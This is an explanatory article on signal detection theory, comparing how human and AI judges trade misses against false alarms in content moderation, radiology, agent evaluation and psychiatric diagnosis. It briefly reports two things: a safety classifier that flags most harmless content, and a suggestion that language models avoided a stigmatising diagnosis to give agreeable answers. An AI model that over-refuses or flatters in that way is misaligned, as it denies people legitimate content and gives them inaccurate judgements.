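# Conservative and Liberal Error Profiles: Comparing Human and Machine Judges by What They Miss and What They Wrongly Flag

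## Two kinds of error and the judges who make them

Many judgements involve deciding whether something is present, such as a tumour in a scan, a lie in a statement, or a forbidden remark in a post. A judge can err by missing something that is there or by flagging something that is not. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not distinguish between these errors, so two judges can be equally accurate even if one mostly misses cases and the other mostly flags them wrongly.

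*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested several large language models on 3,356 chatbot answers that human experts had marked as aligned or in conflict with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini matched the experts on 88.6% of the answers and xAI's Grok-4-1-fast on 87.9%. But GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 268 acceptable answers and missed 115 violations, while Grok wrongly flagged 134 and missed 272. A company that filtered these answers with Grok instead of GPT-4o-mini would let through more than twice as many violations but block half as many acceptable answers.

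### The four outcomes

A case is positive if it contains what the judge is looking for and negative if it doesn't. Here the positive cases are the answers that violate the Declaration. A judge flags a case by calling it positive, whether or not it is. There are four possible outcomes, shown here with GPT-4o-mini's counts.

| | Judge flags the case | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
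| Positive (a violation) | Hit: 983 | Miss: 115 | 1,098 |
| Negative (no violation) | False alarm: 268 | Correct rejection: 1,990 | 2,258 |
| Total | 1,251 | 2,105 | 3,356 |

Other fields call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. Four proportions follow from the counts.

| Measure | Meaning | GPT-4o-mini | Grok-4-1-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of positive cases that the judge flags | 89.5% | 75.2% |
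| False-alarm rate | Share of negative cases that the judge flags | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are positive | 32.7% | 32.7% |

Psychologists call recall the "hit rate," and doctors call it "sensitivity." Doctors usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. They call precision "positive predictive value" and the base rate "prevalence." F1, a measure common in machine learning, averages precision and recall into one number.

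Recall and the false-alarm rate each describe one row of the first table, so in principle neither depends on what share of the cases are positive. Precision combines the two rows, so it does depend on that share. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports on 3,902 emergency head scans, of which 176 showed bleeding inside the skull, a base rate of 4.5%. The best of the three programs had a recall of 90.3%, close to GPT-4o-mini's on its own task, and a false-alarm rate of only 1.0%, less than a tenth of GPT-4o-mini's. Yet its precision, 80.3%, was hardly better than GPT-4o-mini's, because bleeds were so rare that even at this low rate, false alarms made up a fifth of the scans it flagged. An error profile, meaning a judge's two error rates on a given task, is therefore incomplete without the base rate and the instructions under which it was measured.

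### Conservative and liberal judges

A judge seldom has conclusive evidence. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* describes how physicians decide whether to transfer an injured patient. They perceive injuries on a scale from very minor to severe. Patients who need a transfer overlap on that scale with patients who don't, because an injury can look more or less serious than it is. Each physician transfers every patient above some threshold on the scale. If the physician raises the threshold, fewer patients are transferred unnecessarily, but more who need a transfer are kept. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

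A judge with a high threshold for flagging is conservative, and one with a low threshold is liberal. The terms are not political here. Signal detection theory measures the threshold's position with the criterion (c), which is above zero for a conservative judge and below zero for a liberal one. A separate number, d', measures discrimination, which is how well the judge's evidence separates positive from negative cases, wherever the threshold lies.

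A related pair of terms compares totals. GPT-4o-mini flagged 1,251 answers when only 1,098 were violations, which is over-diagnosis, and Grok flagged 960, which is under-diagnosis. (Medicine also uses "overdiagnosis" more narrowly, for finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient.)

Two equally accurate judges can differ in more than their thresholds. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, doctors tried to pick out 21 spine scan reports written by a language model from 104 written by radiologists. A general practitioner and a trainee each classified 82 of the 125 correctly. The general practitioner missed 4 machine-written reports and wrongly flagged 39 human ones, while the trainee missed 18 and wrongly flagged 25. The trainee therefore flagged 14% of the machine-written reports but 24% of the human ones, which is worse than guessing. The trainee matched the general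 practitioner's accuracy only because most of the reports were human-written and the trainee flagged fewer reports overall.

### The same structure in different fields

The head scans show both sorts of difference. One radiology reader missed 24 bleeds and raised 21 false alarms, while the best program missed 17 and raised 39. Their accuracies were nearly equal, at 98.8% and 98.6%, so the program looks more liberal, although a gap of seven bleeds among 176 could easily be chance. A second reader missed 8 and raised 17 false alarms, fewer of each than the first reader or the program. Moving a threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so the second reader was better at telling bleeds from everything else.

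*Artificial intelligence for ultrasound-based differentiation of soft tissue liposarcoma from benign masses* reports a similar contrast in a much smaller sample, where the judges differed by only a few cases. An AI model missed 1 of 25 cancers and raised 2 false alarms among 70 benign lumps. One specialist missed 5 cancers and raised no false alarms, and the other missed 4 and raised 1.

In a criminal trial, guilt is the positive case, so convicting an innocent defendant is a false alarm and acquitting a guilty one is a miss. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* compares a judge, who begins by presuming innocence and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, to a scientist who begins by presuming that a drug has no effect. That standard of proof is a high threshold, so courts are conservative by design.

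Platforms that remove harmful posts face this choice at a vast scale. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters took down content. In remarks quoted by Truth on the Market (2025), he said the trade-off was that Meta would catch less bad material but remove fewer innocent people's posts. Language models that do the same work can differ widely in the errors they make. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, flagged nearly everything, harmful or not. Averaged over several test sets, it flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, flagged 10% of the harmless content and missed 54% of the harmful content. Both models date from 2024.

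In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models review recordings of AI agents operating a computer and decide whether each agent had completed its task. GPT-5 and Claude-Sonnet-4-6 were about equally accurate, at 87.4% and 87.7%, but they made different errors. GPT-5 caught 87.9% of the failures and wrongly rejected 13.2% of the successes, while Claude caught 80.3% and wrongly rejected 2.5%. When judges are looking for failures, GPT-5 is the *liberal* one because it flags them more readily, even though most people would call it the stricter judge and Claude the more lenient.

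Papers differ on which verdict they count as positive. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests how well small language models check other models' answers, about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. *SLMJury* calls these false positives because it treats "correct" as the positive verdict, but they are misses if the judge's job is to find mistakes. Comparing published error rates without accounting for this difference can make a conservative judge look liberal.

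### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers distinguished the two kinds of error before statisticians did. William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1897), wrote that people who want knowledge have two duties, to know the truth and to avoid error, and that these are "two separable laws". Someone who believes nothing avoids all error but learns nothing. James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a wound.

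James agreed with Clifford that it is wise to wait for evidence when nothing forces a choice, as in most scientific questions. But a judge who must answer yes or no faces what James called a forced option, because leaving a case unflagged is also a verdict and may be false. The judge cannot suspend belief, as Clifford advised, and can only choose which kind of mistake to risk more often.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the choice a mathematical form. They looked for a rule of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, without hoping to learn whether each separate hypothesis was true. One such rule is to calculate a number from the data and reject the hypothesis if the number exceeds a set limit. This rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. Raising the limit can make the risk of rejecting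 a true hypothesis as small as anyone likes, but it also makes a false one more likely to be accepted.

Neyman and Pearson used the example of a criminal trial to ask whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. They answered that it depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals and on current views about punishment. Mathematics could be used to control the risks of both errors, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". Textbooks now call rejecting a true hypothesis a Type I error and accepting a false one a Type II error. When the hypothesis is that nothing is there, a Type I error is a false alarm and a Type II error is a miss.

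The sociologist Thomas Scheff argued in *Decision rules, types of error, and their consequences in medical diagnosis* (1963) that professions settle the balance between the two kinds of error by custom. When the evidence is thin or conflicting, judges, juries and doctors lean towards the error they feel is less harmful. The legal rule is that it is better to acquit the guilty than to convict the innocent, while the medical rule is that it is better to treat the healthy than to dismiss the sick. In the terms used above, law is conservative and medicine is liberal. Sociologists still use this contrast, as in *Blurring boundaries or structural coupling?*.

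White and Nanan (2003), in *Clinical Decision Making Part I*, collect older evidence for the medical rule. A 1959 summary of 14,867 chest films read for tuberculosis listed 1,216 false alarms and 24 misses, from which White and Nanan infer that doctors found false alarms about 50 times more acceptable than misses. The counts cannot support that figure, because healthy people usually far outnumber the sick in such a series, so even a reader who favored neither kind of error would produce many false alarms. White and Nanan also do not give the number of active cases, so the 24 misses could be a small or large share of them.

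White and Nanan's other example is a 1945 study of 1,000 schoolchildren, 611 of whom had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended surgery for 174. A second group of doctors examined the remaining 215 and recommended it for 99. A third group examined the 116 still left and again chose nearly half. White and Nanan blame the rule "when in doubt, take it out", but a low threshold does not seem enough to explain this. If the doctors had applied a fixed standard with any consistency, each round should have selected a smaller share than the one before. Either their judgements had little to do with the tonsils, or they compared each child with the others in the group.

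The medical rule of presuming illness also has exceptions. White and Nanan note that in screening, where doctors test people with no complaint, the profession presumes health and worries about labelling healthy people as ill. For ordinary medicine, they take illness as the starting hypothesis, so their Type 1 error is dismissing a sick patient, the reverse of the usual textbook example. "Miss" and "false alarm" are safer terms because their meanings don't depend on the starting hypothesis.

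### What a machine judge is

A machine judge is a program that answers the yes-or-no question itself. Some machine judges are scoring classifiers, which give each case a number, such as the estimated probability that a scan shows a bleed. They flag the case if the number exceeds a threshold that a person has chosen. Adjusting that threshold changes the balance between the two errors, as *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains for medical tests.

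Other judges are prompted language models. Such a model receives the case and a question in ordinary words, computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and writes a reply from those probabilities. It answers "misaligned" when its training and the wording of the question have made that answer likelier than "aligned". Nobody has chosen a numerical threshold, but the model behaves as if it had one. Human judges are similar in that instructions may shift their threshold, but we can't read its value directly.

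A judge that returns a label can also offer an adjustable threshold if it returns a rating as well. Raad and colleagues had each model give both, with ratings from 1 (fully aligned) to 9 (fully misaligned), in one step and without written reasoning. A user could ignore the label and flag every answer rated 4 or higher, or 7 or higher. How finely the user can adjust the threshold depends on how the model uses the scale. Grok's ratings clustered at 1, close to a plain yes or no, while ChatGPT's spread more widely and would give a user more thresholds to choose from.

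## Telling skill apart from readiness to say yes

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of cases apart (discrimination) from how much evidence the judge needs before saying yes (the threshold). Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, and in 1954 psychologists began using it to study how people detect faint signals.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give two examples of why skill needs to be separated from readiness to say yes. Hypnotised people sometimes recall more, but they also report more things that never happened. Hypnosis may improve their memory or only make them readier to report memories they are unsure of, and a count of correct memories can't show which. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they have become more reluctant to flag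 items. Remedies for that reluctance would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence, which a single number can represent. The evidence might be how suspicious a shadow on a scan looks to a doctor, or how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as a language model's next word.

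Positive cases give more evidence on average, but the evidence varies within both kinds of case. The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence for each kind follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the two curves have the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d'. If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the judge can only guess. As d' grows, the curves overlap less.

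Recall (H) is the share of the positive curve above the judge's threshold, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of the negative curve above it.

Suppose two judges, A and B, both have a d' of 2. If the negative curve is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the positive curve is centred at 2, and the midpoint between them is 1. Judge A sets the threshold half a standard deviation above the midpoint, and Judge B sets it half a standard deviation below.

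| | Judge A (conservative) | Judge B (liberal) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the evidence scale | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Recall (H) | 0.691 | 0.933 |
| False-alarm rate (FA) | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| Errors on 100 positive and 100 negative cases | 31 misses, 7 false alarms | 7 misses, 31 false alarms |
| Accuracy when half the cases are positive | 81% | 81% |

The two judges are equally skilled and, on an even mix of cases, equally accurate. Their errors are mirror images.

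### Calculating d' and c

With real judges, researchers usually see only the answers and have to work back from the error rates to the curves. They use a function called z, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The value z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.691) is 0.5 and z(0.067) is −1.5. Spreadsheets and statistics programs have it built in. The two measures are:

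d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

For Judge A, z(H) is 0.5 and z(FA) is −1.5, so d' = 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 and c = −½ (0.5 − 1.5) = +0.5. For Judge B, z(H) is 1.5 and z(FA) is −0.5, so d' is again 2 and c is −0.5.

The formulas work because z(H) is how far the threshold lies below the centre of the positive curve, and z(FA) is how far it lies below the centre of the negative curve. The difference between these distances is the gap between the centres. The average of the distances is how far the threshold lies below the midpoint between the centres, and the minus sign makes c positive when the threshold lies above that midpoint.

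People in a study of attention performed almost exactly like Judge A. People who are concentrating on one thing often fail to report something else in plain view, and psychologists have usually concluded that they didn't see it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, showed people a display in which an unexpected object sometimes appeared, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of people shown the object said yes, as did 7% of those not shown it. These rates give a c of 0.45 and a d' of about 2.0. In another experiment, people who denied noticing an extra line still correctly chose which side of the screen it had been on 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. So at least some of the misses came from reluctance to say yes. Each person answered only once, so the figures describe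 the group as a whole, and individuals may have had quite different thresholds.

The same formulas, applied to the counts given earlier for head scans, spine reports and chatbot answers, separate skill from readiness in each.

| Task | Judge | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding on head scans | First radiology reader | 3.6 | +0.72 |
| | Best program | 3.6 | +0.50 |
| | Second radiology reader | 4.3 | +0.46 |
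| Machine-written spine reports | General practitioner | 1.2 | −0.28 |
| | Trainee | −0.4 | +0.89 |
| Chatbot answers that violate human rights | GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 | −0.04 |
| | Grok-4-1-fast | 2.2 | +0.44 |

The first radiology reader and the program were about equally good at recognising bleeds, and differed mainly in how readily they reported one. The general practitioner and the trainee were equally accurate on the spine reports, but the general practitioner could partly tell them apart and the trainee could not. Comparing d' makes sense only within a task, because d' depends on how hard the cases are as well as on the judge.

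The separation is useful only if a judge's threshold can move without changing d'. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which different definitions of "reasonable doubt" changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran a similar test on language models that had to decide whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The models were told in the prompt either that 20% of the texts came from an AI or that 80% did. In many comparisons, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, so its criterion could hardly move. In all 14 comparisons without that problem, the higher figure made the models readier to answer "AI". It reliably changed d' in only three, and the average change was 0.10. The separation is therefore imperfect but holds well enough to be useful.

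### One curve for each level of discrimination

Suppose Judge A gradually lowers the threshold without getting better or worse at the task. At c = +1.5, recall is 31% and the false-alarm rate is 0.6%. At c = 0 they are 84% and 16%, and at c = −1.5 they are 99% and 69%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the judge flags nothing to the opposite corner, where the judge flags everything. Judges A and B fall at two points on the same curve.

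A more skilled judge has a curve that comes closer to perfect recall with no false alarms, while a judge who guesses has a straight diagonal line. The area under the curve measures how well a judge separates positive from negative cases, regardless of the threshold used. Judges A and B both have an area of 0.92, so, shown one positive and one negative case, each would pick out the positive one 92% of the time.

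The curve shows why a high false-alarm rate does not by itself make a judge too liberal. A hypothetical second judge who flags 31% of negative cases, as Judge B does, but has a recall of only 69% would have a d' of 1 and a c of 0. This judge discriminates poorly but has no leaning either way. If Judge B raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 7%, recall would still be 69%. If the second judge did the same, recall would fall to 31%, so advice to be more careful would lead that judge to miss most of the positive cases.

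### Evidence ordered the wrong way round

The trainee's d' was below zero because the trainee flagged a larger share of human reports than of machine-written ones. In the standard model, no threshold can produce this result if positive cases give more evidence on average. The positive curve then lies to the right of a negative curve of the same width, so more of it is above any threshold. A very high or very low threshold brings recall and the false-alarm rate close together, but recall remains higher.

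Stanislaw and Todorov say d' can still be negative because the judge may have confused the answers, saying yes when meaning no, or because the sample may have been too small. Chance could easily explain the trainee's result, since there were only 21 machine-written reports. A judge can also get a negative d' by misreading the evidence, taking signs of a negative case for signs of a positive one.

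Laubrock found this in several small open models. He used German texts by humans and AIs, and measured how strongly each model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" for each text, which gives a d' that does not depend on the threshold. For segments of newspaper articles, the chat version of Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.30. Given one AI-written and one human-written segment, it would give the AI-written one the higher "AI" score only about 18% of the time. Yet a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the texts almost perfectly.

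The models seem to have used the wrong cues. In a set of short chat messages, most of the models trained as assistants treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, but the AI messages relied more on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones.

In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A model that answers "human" nearly every time may seem too cautious, but if it rates human texts as more machine-like than machine-written ones, lowering its threshold would mostly flag more human texts. Reversing all its answers is not a safe remedy either, because the ranking can be backwards for one kind of text and correct for another. After its assistant training, Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on the chat messages and +0.68 on textbook summaries. Adding 16 correctly labelled examples to the prompt helped more. It reliably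 raised d' on the chat messages in 8 of 11 conditions, though some models stayed below zero.

### When the curves have different widths

The standard formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, which is often false. In word-memory tests, for example, the evidence from studied words nearly always varies more than the evidence from new ones. *Greater target or lure variability?* (Chen, Heathcote and colleagues, 2023) notes two exceptions, one in short-term memory and one in eyewitness memory, where the new items varied more.

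When the two curves have unequal widths, d' depends on the threshold. Suppose Judges A and B keep their thresholds, but the positive curve is 1.25 times as wide as the negative one. Judge A's recall becomes 66% and Judge B's becomes 88%, while their false-alarm rates stay the same. The formula now gives a d' of 1.9 for Judge A and 1.7 for Judge B. Judge A looks more skilled, although the two still differ only in their thresholds.

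Researchers can detect the problem from ratings but not from a single pair of error rates. Each cut-off on the rating scale gives its own pair, so a scale with nine ratings gives eight pairs. If the evidence follows bell curves, plotting z(H) against z(FA) for all the pairs gives a straight line. Its slope is the width of the negative curve divided by the width of the positive one, so a slope of 1 means the widths are equal.

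In human memory research, the slope is typically about 0.8. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured it for three small language models answering trivia questions. Correct answers were the positive cases, and the evidence was the probability the model assigned to its own answer. At a standard setting, the slope was 0.78 for a model without assistant training and 0.63 and 0.57 for two models with it. The equal-width assumption may therefore fit some language models less well than it fits people, although Cacioli tested only one kind of task.

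*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* recommends a measure called d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for different widths. If s is the slope, then:

d<sub>a</sub> = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

In the example with the wider positive curve, s is 0.8 and d<sub>a</sub> is 1.77 for both judges, as it should be. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d'.

Unequal widths also create an exception to the rule that no threshold can push recall below the false-alarm rate. A wider positive curve has a longer lower tail, so an extremely low threshold can leave a larger share of positive than negative cases unflagged. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* gives a formula for where this starts. With a slope of 0.57 and centres separated by two of the negative curve's standard deviations, it starts when the judge flags 99.6% of negative cases, far more than the trainee's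 24%.

### Rates of 0 or 1

The formulas don't give usable results if a judge makes no errors of one kind, because z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. One of the ultrasound specialists described earlier raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the cancers. The formulas would give that specialist an infinite d', which can't be right.

The usual remedies adjust the counts slightly. One adds 0.5 to each of the four outcome counts before calculating the rates, even if none is zero. Another replaces only rates of 0 with 1/(2N) and rates of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate. Hautus (1995) compared the two methods in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* by simulating judges with a known d'. Adding 0.5 usually came closer, and its errors were always underestimates. The other method could err in either direction, sometimes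 badly. For a very liberal judge with a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, its estimate of d' from 100 trials averaged 0.56.

With 0.5 added to each outcome count, the specialist has a d' of about 3.3 and a c of +0.83. The AI model in the same study has a d' of about 3.4 and a c of +0.12. They therefore seem to have differed mainly in their thresholds, although the estimates are rough because there were only 25 cancers.

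### What else can move c

The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the positive and negative cases in a test, so it changes if the cases change. Suppose Judge A takes a harder test in which the negative cases look more like positive ones, so that the negative curve is centred at 1 instead of 0. Judge A keeps the same threshold of 1.5. Recall is still 69%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 31% and c falls from +0.5 to 0, which makes Judge A appear neutral even though only the cases have changed.

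For this reason, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, argue that values of c from different tests cannot be compared. They built a test with a fixed scale. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3, and "yes" is correct above zero. A model's criterion is the score at which it would say yes half the time. Across 18 models, this criterion had almost no correlation with c on three of four other tests of when to act. On the fourth, the correlation was moderate but depended on three models. Differences between the tests' cases could explain this, as could models using different thresholds for different tasks.

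A judge may also prefer one of the answer words. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured using it. A model that needs strong evidence before acting should look reluctant under both wordings, while a model that favours "no" should look reluctant under the original wording and eager under the reversed one. After the researchers removed the preference for "no", 4 of 16 models showed little reluctance, while the other 12 remained conservative. People can have such preferences too. When Nartker and colleagues asked people whether an extra line had been red or blue, the answers leaned strongly towards "blue".

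### Three meanings of "too liberal"

People who call a judge too liberal may be making any of three claims, and each needs different information.

| Claim | What it compares | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| c is below zero | The threshold with the midpoint between the two curves | Both error rates |
| The threshold is too low for the situation | The threshold with the one that would give the best results | Both error rates, the base rate, and the costs and benefits of each outcome |
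| The judge flags more cases than exist | The number of flagged cases with the number of positive cases | The counts of false alarms and misses |

A judge flags more cases than are actually positive whenever false alarms outnumber misses. This can happen even with a high threshold if most cases are negative. The best head-scan program was conservative, with a c of +0.50, but it flagged 198 scans when only 176 showed a bleed. Judge A would do the same if fewer than about 18% of cases were positive.

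Whether a threshold suits the situation is a separate matter again. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed an experiment in which people heard a high or a low tone and said which it was. A correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low", so it paid to say "high" when in doubt. If "high" counts as the positive answer, the best criterion for people with the typical d' of 3.5 was −0.4. Volunteers without mood or anxiety symptoms averaged −0.13. They were liberal, since c was below zero, but they were not liberal enough to earn the most money. At that criterion they would also say "high" slightly more often than high tones occurred, if the two tones were equally common. Volunteers with symptoms averaged +0.05, even further from the best value. (Locke and Robinson call both groups "conservative", by which they mean that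 their criteria lay closer to zero than the best one did.)

The best criterion also depends on d', because a judge with weaker evidence should give more weight to the rewards. With the same rewards and equally common tones, the best criterion for a d' of 2 is about −0.7. Judge B's criterion of −0.5 would be too conservative for that task, but too liberal for someone with a d' of 3.5.

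## What precision, recall and F1 show and hide

Many papers on AI report precision, recall and F1 but not d' or c, so readers have to work out from those three scores which way a judge errs.

### The formulas and a useful ratio

The three measures need only three of the four outcome counts:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

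F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, which lies closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average does. With a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, the ordinary average is 55% but F1 is only 18%. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it in counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The denominator of F1 is the number of cases flagged plus the number of positive cases, so it counts false alarms and misses together. For the chatbot answers described earlier, F1 is 0.84 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Grok. These scores don't show that most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false alarms and most of Grok's were missed violations.

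Precision and recall do show it. Dividing one by the other cancels the hits:

recall / precision = cases flagged / positive cases

The ratio of recall to precision is above 1 exactly when false alarms outnumber misses. For GPT-4o-mini it is 89.5 / 78.6 = 1.14, so the model flagged 14% more answers than there were violations. For Grok it is 0.87. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) gives the same relation with the ratio inverted.

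The ratio detects over-diagnosis and under-diagnosis but not the position of the threshold. To find c, a reader also needs the false-alarm rate, which follows from precision and recall if the paper states the base rate, b:

false-alarm rate = recall × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

GPT-4o-mini's figures give 11.9%, the same as the counts. If a paper leaves out the base rate, readers can't calculate d' or c.

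### Two disorders, two opposite profiles

In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues compared 16 language models and variants with six mental health professionals. The judges read transcripts of interviews in which seven Polish people told their life stories. Three had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder and one was healthy. Four other experts had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. The judges could name any personality disorder or none. Each professional read each transcript once, and each model read it three times.

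| Disorder | Judges | Recall | Precision | F1 | Diagnoses made per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Models | 97.9% | 72.7% | 83.4% | 1.35 |
| | Clinicians | 66.7% | 100% | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Narcissistic | Models | 3.5% | 100% | 6.7% | 0.03 |
| | Clinicians | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.33 |

On borderline disorder, the models and the clinicians have nearly the same F1 but make opposite errors. The percentages imply that the models gave this diagnosis in 141 of 144 readings of borderline patients' interviews and in 53 of 192 readings of the others. The clinicians gave it in 10 of 15 readings of borderline patients' interviews and in none of the others. These figures cover five of the six clinicians, because one declined to give definite diagnoses. With 0.5 added to each count, d' is about 2.6 for the models and 2.4 for the clinicians, and c is −0.7 and +0.8, so the two groups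 differed mainly in how readily they made the diagnosis.

The same models diagnosed narcissism in only 5 of 144 readings. All five came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which recognised one patient each. Most of the 16 models scored 12 out of 21 overall, the score a model would get by diagnosing every borderline and healthy interview correctly and every narcissistic one wrongly. Calling these models liberal or conservative without naming the disorder would therefore make no sense.

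Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoided a stigmatising word because their training rewards agreeable answers. They cite as evidence that the models rated the severity of the narcissistic patients' disorders correctly in 41% of readings, against 22% for the clinicians. But the severity scale was the same for every personality disorder, so a model could call a narcissistic patient borderline and still rate the severity correctly. The ratings therefore don't show that the models recognised narcissism but avoided the word.

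When judges choose among several categories, the categories' error rates are also linked. The models gave the healthy person a wrong diagnosis in only 6 of 48 readings, so at least 47 of their 53 false borderline diagnoses must have gone to narcissistic patients. Each of those 47 was a false alarm for borderline and a miss for narcissism. The models may therefore have missed some cases of narcissism because they overdiagnosed other disorders, rather than because they required strong evidence to diagnose narcissism. They also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times, though none of the patients had it.

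With three patients per disorder, the results could depend on one unusual interview. Sixteen models read each interview three times, which gives a good estimate of how those models respond to these seven people but little evidence of how they would respond to others. One healthy person is too few to estimate how often the models would diagnose healthy people in general. The clinicians, who would normally meet their patients, agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (kappa = 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

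### What F1 leaves out

The formula for F1 does not include correct rejections. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had judged another 100,000 harmless answers and passed every one. Its false-alarm rate would fall from 11.9% to 0.3%, but its F1 would still be 0.84.

F1's omission of true negatives suits document search, the field that made the measure popular. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, trace the formula to Dice and Sørensen, who introduced it independently in ecology in the 1940s. C. J. van Rijsbergen rediscovered it in the 1970s for research on document search. Someone searching a large archive doesn't care how many millions of irrelevant documents the system left out, and often nobody can count them. Powers accepts F1 for such tasks but objects to its use where both positive and negative answers matter.

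His example comes from programs that label words by their part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb otherwise. Some developers raised their F1 by having the program call it a noun every time. If nouns are the positive cases, this gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.95, though the program no longer distinguishes the noun from the verb. The same answers have an F1 of 0 if verbs are the positive cases.

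The choice of positive class also matters for judges who can tell positive cases from negative ones. When half the cases are positive, Judge A has a precision of 91% and an F1 of 0.79, and Judge B has a precision of 75% and an F1 of 0.83. Their errors are mirror images, so Judge B's F1 is higher only because the class B rarely misses is the one labeled positive. If "absent" were the positive class, the two F1 scores would swap.

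### Weighting misses more heavily

F-beta is a more general measure that lets the user say how much recall matters relative to precision:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × hits / [(1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false alarms]

The Fβ score equals F1 when β is 1. In the denominator, each miss counts four times as much as a false alarm when β is 2, and a quarter as much when β is 0.5. Judge A's F2 is 0.73 and Judge B's is 0.89. The order reverses for F0.5, where Judge A scores 0.86 and Judge B scores 0.78.

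Few medical researchers use this option. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

They also argue that no β chosen in advance would work reliably. They imagine using tests to decide who needs a biopsy for a cancer that becomes incurable if doctors miss it. A fifth of the patients have the disease, and doctors would accept up to 10 biopsies, perhaps 20, to find one cancer.

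| Test | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Cancers found per 10,000 patients | Biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 40% | 0.51 | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 1,900 | 5,900 |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 53% | 0.48 | 1,980 | 6,220 |

The specific test has the highest F1 but misses 800 cancers. The extremely sensitive test would find 780 of those but require 4,220 more biopsies, or between five and six for each extra cancer found. The doctors would gladly accept that tradeoff.

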